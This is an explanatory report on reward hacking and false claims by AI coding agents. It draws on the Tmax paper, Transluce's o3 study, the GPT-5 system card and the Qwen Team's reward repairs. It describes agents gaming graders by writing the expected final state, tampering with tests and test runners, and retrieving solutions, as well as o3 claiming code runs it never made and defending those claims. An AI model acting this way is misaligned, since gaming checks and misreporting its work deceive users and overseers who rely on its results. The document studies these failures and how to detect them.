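*TMAX* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes training an agent that works through a command line. A program usually scores what the agent leaves behind. In one attempt, the agent couldn't read the documents its task depended on. It reasoned that the grader probably checked the final state and wrote that state directly, but the attempt scored zero.

A score of zero can't have reinforced the trick. Tmax compares attempts at the same task in groups of 32 and makes those that score below the group's average less likely. If all 32 score the same, the software ignores them. The agent may have learned the trick on other tasks with weaker checks, or the underlying Qwen model may have picked it up in earlier training. Another possible source is text about programming, where people often discuss what a test will check. The trick may also have been a last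 resort, since an agent that can't read its documents has no proper way to finish the task.

This kind of reasoning occurs in frontier models as well as small research models. OpenAI studies it in its own models and notes that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

Weak checks were common in the Tmax tasks. Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review their original 14,601 tasks, which another language model had generated. It flagged 76.4% for checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and 10.9% for leaking the answer or the tests. It found problems in all but 7.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol then repaired what it could, and the researchers dropped 1,036 tasks.

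| 9-billion-parameter model | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 49.4 | 20.5 |
| Trained on the original tasks | 59.8 | 27.3 |
| Trained on the repaired tasks | 65.6 | 29.6 |

The original tasks produced most of the improvement, so training against a check that misses a lot can still be useful. The repairs added about 6 points on the first benchmark, while the difference on the second is within the margin of error. Ivison and colleagues think the repairs helped by making the model less likely to rely on shortcuts. But they didn't count shortcuts before and after, and the repairs could also have helped by making the tasks clearer or more consistent.

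### Claims of actions the model never took

A user who reads only a model's reply can't tell whether the model did what it describes. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues. They found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 often described actions it had never taken and defended the claims when users questioned them. It said it had run code, sometimes on its own laptop, although it had no tool for running code. In one conversation, it claimed to have generated and tested a large prime number. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying error.

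Transluce suggested several explanations. Models make things up in general, and people often write that they ran a program on their laptop, so o3 may have imitated such text. But OpenAI's reasoning models made false claims about running code more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which also learned from human text, so something about training for reasoning may contribute. If that training rewards correct final answers and gives no credit for admitting that a task is impossible, a model always does better to guess confidently. A model trained with a code tool could also keep reporting that it used the tool after the tool is removed.

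Another explanation is that o3 could not see its earlier reasoning, because OpenAI's software removed it from the conversation. When a user asked how it had reached an answer, o3 had no record to consult and could produce a plausible story even if training had never rewarded it for deceiving people. More than one of these explanations may be true, and Transluce had no access to the training runs that could have shown which were.

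How to classify this case depends on what the judge received in training. If it received only the reply, the missing action was outside its view. If it received a full record with no code tool in it and still accepted the claim, it misread what it was shown.

Later models do better on several tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting this. When OpenAI then asked o3 and GPT-5 about images it had removed from the prompt, o3 answered confidently about 87% of the time and GPT-5 about 9%. In conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, a monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. The missing-image test is the stronger evidence, because the monitor relied on the written reasoning and would miss deception that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

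Google DeepMind reports a similar improvement between two more recent models. According to company figures reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits* (O'Shei, 2026), Gemini 4 Carbon made half as many unsupported claims as Argon and had no successful cheating attempts on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. The Google and OpenAI tests differ, so their results can't be combined into a single trend.

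### How one developer changed its coding rewards

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives the most detailed account of repairs. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, trained coding agents on tasks from real software projects. The usual reward comes from running tests on the final code, so it depends on whether the tests pass and not on how the agent got there.

Some tests checked functions unrelated to the task or required the typos in the original programmer's output, and some instructions referred to private conversations that the agent couldn't read. Such faulty tasks were much more common among those the agent never solved. The Qwen Team built a judge that explores the project and compares the tests with the instructions. Training only on tasks that passed this review improved results on two outside benchmarks and left a third about the same.

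The team also removed later changes from each project's history, because these could reveal the answer, and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then reviewed complete records of the agents' behaviour for possible shortcuts.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Passed the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | – | 60.0% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
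| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| Tampering with the software that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Only the last behaviour was associated with a much higher pass rate. The others may still have helped, because agents may tamper with tests mainly when they are already stuck on a hard task. Not every entry is cheating, since honest programmers also search a project's history, and an ordinary misunderstanding can produce code that fits the visible tests too closely.

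The Qwen Team added the quality review and a monitor that examines the agent's behaviour. Across three versions of the SWE-Bench benchmark, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If these two groups make up all the solved tasks, the total share solved fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. A developer who looked only at the total would have concluded that the changes made the agent worse.

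Unlike the accidental penalty at Google, this monitor examines commands, file access and network use. An agent can stop mentioning a published fix and still use it, but it can't easily download the fix without leaving a command in the record. To avoid the penalty, it usually has to act differently. It could still find a shortcut that the monitor doesn't recognize. If the same monitor also counted the hacks, the 0.56% figure would omit such shortcuts.

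For web pages, the team found another exploit. Judges that read only the source code gave longer code higher scores. A judge that operated the page in a browser was less vulnerable to this, since extra code doesn't make a button work.

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can stay effective as models improve, and calls reward hacking an inevitable result of sustained optimization toward an imperfect objective. It cites Skalse and colleagues for this, although they stress that hackability doesn't guarantee hacking. The Qwen results do support continued monitoring, because agents sought out solutions even after the team closed the obvious leaks. The results also suggest that some repairs can last. For example, after the team cleaned up the project histories, agents that searched them no longer passed more often than average.
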